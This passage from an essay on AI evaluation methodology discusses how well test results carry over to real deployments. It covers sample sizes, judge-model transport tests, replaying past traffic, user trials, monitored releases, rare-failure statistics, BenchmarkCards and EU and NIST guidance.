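which falls below 5% at $n = 67$. If she then chooses the system that the accepted hypothesis favours, her expected regret is at most $0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$ under either hypothesis. No number of source tests could guarantee less than 0.15.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative sample size because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. If answers are either right or wrong, an exact calculation shows that 24 cases are enough, with a pass mark of 19. Even one target case is evidence, because a right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the A-stable hypothesis by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and a wrong answer divides them by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. Source results leave the odds unchanged.

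The sample can be this small because the two hypotheses are far apart. To separate 90% from 88% in the same way, the evaluator would need nearly 15,000 cases. She also needs more cases if she wants a guarantee for each group of users. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases give an 80% chance of certifying that an error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases, and 50 groups certified together need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the 50 groups need 13,407 each.

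### What the 67 cases assume

The test cases have to be representative of those the system will receive. If A gets 90% right by day and 30% at night, and half of all cases arrive at night, its accuracy is 60%, but a test on 67 daytime cases will probably give an estimate near 90%. The cases also have to be independent. Sixty-seven images of ten patients provide less information than images of 67 patients, because errors on the same patient tend to occur together.

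The labels must be correct too. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the labeller gets one in five cases wrong at random. A system with 90% accuracy then agrees with the labels in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of cases, and one with 60% accuracy agrees in 56%. Both figures are below the pass mark, so the evaluator would reject A more often than not even if it were the better system. If she knew the labeller's error rate, she could lower the pass mark to 65%, but she would then need 185 cases by Hoeffding's inequality.

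Finally, the calculation treats the target as fixed. Cases from March give no information about a scanner that the hospital installs in April.

### Labelled samples of real use

A random sample of real cases with expert labels is the most direct evidence of accuracy. It covers the actual mix of inputs, but it doesn't show what people do with the answers. It is also expensive, so developers often have a language model grade answers instead. This assumes that the model's grades mean the same thing for every system.

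Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to check this assumption. A cheap grader scores every answer, and a better, more expensive grader scores a sample. From one system's answers, the evaluator learns a function $f$ that predicts the expensive score $Y$ from the cheap score $S$ and other information $X$, such as the answer's length. Before using $f$ for a new system, she applies a *transport test*. She has the expensive grader score a sample of the new system's answers and tests whether

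$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the new system's true average minus the average that $f$ predicts, so it equals the error she would make by relying on $f$.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous language models. They learned $f$ from answers by Llama 3.3 70B. $f$ passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the same model with different instructions, and for a larger model. It failed for a version set up to give poor and confusing answers, where the average difference was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts were the same for every version, so comparing inputs could not have revealed the problem.

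The paper's account of how this affected the ranking is hard to follow. Landesberg and Narayan say that the unhelpful version still ranked last because its corrected score, about 0.48, was well below the others' scores of about 0.75. But if its corrected score were 0.48, its uncorrected score would be 0.79, which would have put it above the others. Since the method ordered about 94% of pairs correctly on average, 0.48 is probably the score before correction.

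A deliberately bad system is also easy to catch. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new system. If the differences for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.056, but less than a 20% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02. A system that passes may still have a small shift, so a confidence interval would be more informative than a "pass". The test can also miss errors that cancel out, as when the cheap grader overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing separate bands of scores to find these errors.

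In the main experiment, the expensive grader was GPT-5, so a pass shows agreement with GPT-5's scores. It is a further assumption that users would agree with those scores, since no users were asked. The choice of grader matters, because GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by an average of 0.065 in a separate test.

### Replaying past traffic

An evaluator can run a new system on requests that users sent to the old one, then label the new answers. This tests the new system on real requests before anyone depends on it. But the old system may have affected what users asked. For example, if it was bad at arithmetic, they may have stopped asking it to add. Users' later messages also respond to the old system's answers. Landesberg and Narayan used only the first message of each conversation, which avoids this second problem but leaves the later messages untested.

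The evaluator could save work by also reusing the old answers and their recorded outcomes instead of running the new system. This requires importance weighting, which weights each old answer by the new system's probability of producing it divided by the old system's. Landesberg and Narayan found that even with smoothed weights, this method ordered only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, slightly worse than chance.

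| New system | Effective sample before smoothing | Effective sample after smoothing | Old answers typical of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, second run | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The effective sample is the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision, expressed as a percentage of the recorded answers. Smoothing raises it by making the weights more equal, but can't add answers that the old system never gave. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable, since a second run of the same model should have had an effective sample near 100% before smoothing but had 26.2%.

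Landesberg and Narayan attribute much of the problem to the low figures in the last column, but their formula suggests that these explain only a little of it. If a share $\beta$ of old answers is typical of the new system, the standard error rises by a factor of $0.9/\sqrt{\beta}$, or about 1.3 for the version with different instructions. They report a total factor of about 60 for that version, so most of it must come from the other part of the formula, which measures how differently the two systems spread their probability over answers that both can give. Under either explanation, the method is better suited to short outputs, such as a choice among a few tools, than to free text.

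### Trials with users

Labels on answers don't show whether the answers help anyone. Measuring that takes a randomized trial with users, like the medical trial described earlier.

External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. To address it, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers specify who and what their conclusion covers. A trial with students on a short artificial task may not predict how experienced staff will do at work. A developer may also update the model during the trial, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

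People in the control group may also use the model without permission, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. If the model raises success by 10 points and 30% of the control group secretly use it, the measured gain is only 7 points. The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, the stricter level increases each group from about 385 people to about 650. Small teams may find a trial that large hard to afford, and the model they tested may be out of date by the time they finish.

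### Limited release with monitoring

When a hospital tests a model in two wards, the evidence reflects its real patients, staff and routines, but only in those wards. If the wards volunteered, their staff may be better at using the system than most. Choosing the wards at random and comparing them with other wards over the same months solves much of this problem.

A deployed system can also determine whose outcomes anyone sees. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of hiring, where an employer observes performance mainly for people it has hired. If its screening system wrongly rejects good applicants, the employer has little evidence of those mistakes. It would learn more by also hiring a small random share of the applicants the system rejects, if that is acceptable for the job.

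Monitoring data can be hard to interpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines public records on self-driving cars. California collected reports of *disengagements*, in which a car being tested leaves its automated mode. A company may report few of them simply because it tests on quiet roads. US crash reports to the federal road-safety agency have no matching record of miles driven. Companies also differ in how much they find out about their crashes, so one with better sensors and record-keeping could appear more dangerous. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state the outcome, the amount of use, the driving conditions and the comparison group before treating such records as evidence about which system is safer.

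Even a well-designed monitor can be slow to detect a shift. Priye and colleagues simulated one for a program that sorts user requests by intent and answers only when it is confident. They created a concept shift by turning a fraction of the program's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic. When the shift affected 2.5% of these answers, the detection rate within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%, which most likely refers to the share of simulated runs in which the monitor raised the alarm.

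That low figure is unsurprising if the 2,000 probes were requests, because the monitor then had only about 100 labels, and a rise of 2.5 points would add two or three errors among them. If the error rate was 5% before the shift, a single planned test would need about 540 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 7.5%. Collecting those labels at the same rate would take 10,800 requests, and by then users would have received about 270 extra wrong answers. Labelling more traffic would shorten the delay, and a larger shift would be easier to detect.

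Detecting a shift doesn't guarantee a good remedy. In Priye and colleagues' simulation of a 5% shift, new labels brought the program's precision (the share of its answers that were right) back to 91.3%, but it then answered only about half of all requests. With a 10% shift, it could no longer certify any answers at the required precision and stopped answering.

### Future targets

An evaluator can't sample next year's cases. If she tests a system on a hospital's current cases, she is still sampling from a source environment, though probably one closer to the target than a public benchmark, and she must assume something about how much will change. Suppose the system's accuracy must stay at or above 85%, it is at least 88% now, and she can defend the assumption that it will fall by at most one point a month. She can then conclude that the system will meet the requirement for three months. She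 can't derive the one-point limit from the samples she has already collected.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such limits into the claim. The profile describes how independently an AI agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The claim expires after a fixed period or when something material changes, such as the agent's model, tools or access rights. A list of triggers works best for changes the bank makes itself, such as replacing a model, because the bank may not notice outside changes, such as fraudsters finding a new method.

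### Targets that respond to the system

People may change their behaviour because of the system, as nurses do when they act on its warnings. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish a system's accuracy from the effect of using its scores to allocate opportunities. Accuracy can be high while the effect is zero or negative, so evidence of accuracy isn't enough.

A limited release can measure how people adapt to a model if the release is large enough to make them adapt. If one firm screens job applications with a model, applicants may not know or care. If every large firm uses it, applicants will learn which phrases it rewards and include them. A trial that randomizes individual applicants within one firm would miss this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomizing whole groups where people affect one another, and for hiring that might mean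 whole regional labour markets. Even then, most trials would end too early to measure a response that takes years to develop.

### Rare and harmful failures

If failures occur at a rate $r$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. To rule out a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Lin and colleagues likewise say that showing differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. They cite a study of Waymo's driverless cars by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.14 million miles. That can be enough to compare rates of common crashes with those of human drivers. But even with no fatal crashes in those miles, the study could only have ruled out rates above about one per 2.4 million miles.

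An evaluator can sometimes use target data to estimate how often a hazard occurs and source tests to estimate how often the system fails when it does. Suppose records of ordinary driving show that a child runs into the road once every million miles. A company stages this 3,000 times with a dummy and the car always stops, so with 95% confidence it fails at most about once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the two rates gives at most about one such failure per billion miles. This result holds only if the car responds to a child as it does to the dummy, which is again a linking assumption.

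When a mistake could seriously hurt someone, a hospital can run the model on real patients' cases and record its answers without showing them to doctors. This reveals the model's errors without letting them affect care, but it doesn't show how doctors would use the answers.

### Writing the assumptions down

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes *BenchmarkCards*, on which a benchmark's designers answer factual questions about it once. Anyone who wants to use the system then notes whether each answer fits their own setting. The paper fills one in for the tests in the medical trial where models worked alone. This is a shortened version:

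| Question | Benchmark | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Doctors | No, patients describe their own symptoms |
| Do the cases contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients omit or misreport things |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, users decide |

The second proposal is *staged evaluation*. The evaluator first compares the card with the intended use, then collects a small sample of real conversations and measures how much performance drops on them. If the drop is large, the developer improves the system. Once the drop is small enough, the evaluator ranks the remaining assumptions about people's decisions and outcomes, and tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomized trials. She should use a new sample for the final check, because the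 developer may have fitted the system to the conversations in the first one.

The paper argues that collecting evidence in the target environment takes less work than it seems, since a few samples are enough to test the assumptions about conversations. This is plausible for large drops in performance, as the 67 cases show, but much less plausible for small ones. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet validated BenchmarkCards in practice.

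### What official texts ask

Before the EU finished its rules for general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed external validity as one of four requirements for official evaluations, along with internal validity, reproducibility and portability. They noted that there were no quality standards for such evaluations.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Under its safety chapter, evaluation continues throughout a model's lifecycle, and developers keep assessing whether their safeguards work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code also requires testing methods that match the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Such methods, for instance giving the model the tools it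 will have in use, bring the test environment closer to the target environment, but they don't rule out important differences. METR's (2025) outline of a developer's safety framework, which is keyed to the Code, includes scientific standards for external validity. The Code is voluntary, as Georgetown University's CSET points out, though its purpose is to help developers comply with the binding AI Act.

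Mukundan and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires attention to assumptions about what data measure and represent in high-risk systems. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the national standards institute, calls for systems to be shown to be valid before deployment. Its playbook lists external validity separately and recommends documenting assumptions and responding when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

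NIST's 2026 work is more technical and partly unfinished. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, NIST says that consistent practices for valid evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to quantify uncertainty in benchmark results and estimate how hard each question is. This helps with estimation but not with identification. In August, NIST (2026) requested comments on another draft, including from procurement specialists and other readers of evaluation reports, who have to decide whether a result applies to their own organization. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

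### Whether disclosure is enough

A sceptic could say that writing down an assumption does not test it. A developer who reports "we assume that accuracy carries over to hospitals" has no more evidence than one who doesn't, and the sentence can become boilerplate that nobody reads. The developer also chooses which assumptions to list, and no card would include the marker hypothesis if nobody had noticed the stamps.

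I think this is right about what disclosure can prove, but readers can do more with disclosure than it suggests. A hospital that reads "one message, written by doctors" can reject the assumption immediately, because it knows that its patients write their own messages. If the hospital can't tell whether the assumption holds, it at least knows which data to collect.

Disclosure is more useful when the report also includes how each assumption was checked and what happens if it fails. Hsu and colleagues distinguish claims based on a firm's own records, claims the firm has tested in its own environment, and claims an independent assessor has tested. Landesberg and Narayan refuse to report an absolute score when the transport test fails. Mukundan and colleagues would require an institution to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. For system A, the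 report could state the assumption that its accuracy carries over to the hospital, give its score on the 67 randomly chosen cases, and list the changes, such as a new scanner, that would require a new test.
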